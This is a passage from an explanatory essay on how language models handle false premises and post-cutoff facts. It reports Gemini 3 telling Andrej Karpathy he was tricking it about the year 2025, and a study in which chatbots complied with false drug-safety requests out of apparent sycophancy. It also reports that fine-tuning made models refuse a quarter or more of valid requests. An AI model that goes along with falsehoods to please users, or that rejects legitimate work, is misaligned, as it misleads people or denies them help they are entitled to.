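Gemini 3 made a similar mistake about a much more ordinary fact, the current year. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had access to the model a day before its release in November 2025. It rejected his statement that the year was 2025 and wrote that he was tricking it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that it initially had no internet connection. Once it could look up the date, it wrote an apology and described itself as suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock", as BusinessGhana's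 *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports.

The date is a more revealing case than the invasion because a model should expect people to use it after its training data ends, which makes a user's claim that it is 2025 very plausible. Gemini 3 treated the end of its data as the present, so it seems to have relied too heavily on stored knowledge. But this is one conversation that became news because it was funny, and we can't tell from it how often the model made this mistake.

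### False medical requests

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, documented the opposite error. They gave chatbots requests that treated two names for the same drug as different drugs. A typical request was to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. In earlier tests, the same models had matched brand names to generic names almost perfectly, so they had the knowledge to object.

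GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47. Llama 3 70B rejected the most requests, but fewer than half. These models are old, and the results don't show how current assistants would respond.

A small change to the prompt greatly affected how often the models refused. When Chen and colleagues told the models that they could reject a request, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 and GPT-4 refused 32. When the prompt also suggested recalling the relevant facts first, each refused 47 and correctly explained that the names referred to the same drug. With both hints, Llama 3 8B often refused without giving the right reason, so a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily show that a model has used the relevant facts.

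An answer to the questions about Maduro has to address whether an event happened. A request to explain why one drug is safer takes the false claim for granted, so the model can write a fluent explanation without checking whether the claim is true. The same assistant could easily make both mistakes, denying true news when asked about it directly and accepting a falsehood that a request assumes.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of such requests paired with clear refusals. On requests about cancer drugs, which the examples didn't include, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12% to 100% and Llama's from 30% to 99%. The models also improved on false requests about writers, performers and places. Their scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

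However, the fine-tuned models also became more likely to reject valid requests. GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 of 20 and Llama with 12 of 20. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem because the models gave reasons for refusing, but rejecting a quarter or more of valid requests would frustrate most users. The test is small and contains no explicit suppositions, but it suggests that training a model to reject false premises can make it reject acceptable requests too. A similar side effect could make a model answer "France" to the Paris question.

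### Which stage of training caused the errors?

Chen and colleagues blame instruction tuning and RLHF for the compliance they observed, because both encourage models to be helpful. This is plausible, particularly as OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update for sycophancy that same year. But Chen and colleagues didn't test base models, which might have complied as well. In the examples published by Ouyang and colleagues, GPT-3, which had no post-training, went along with the question about eating socks after meditation.

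The denials of true news probably had several causes too. Pretraining set the models' knowledge cutoff. A base model only continues text and would have been unlikely to accuse Karpathy of deceiving it, so the argumentative replies presumably came partly from post-training. The cause there may have been examples of assistants correcting misinformation, raters' preference for confident answers, or something else. With a commercial chatbot, the company's hidden instructions and the software that decides when to search can also change the answer without further training.

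Ming and colleagues remark in *FaithEval* that they tested only chat models because these had done much better than base models in initial experiments. The remark covers the benchmark as a whole, but if it was also true of the counterfactual questions, post-training would have made models better at following a false text. However, base models may have done worse simply because they are bad at following instructions about how to answer.
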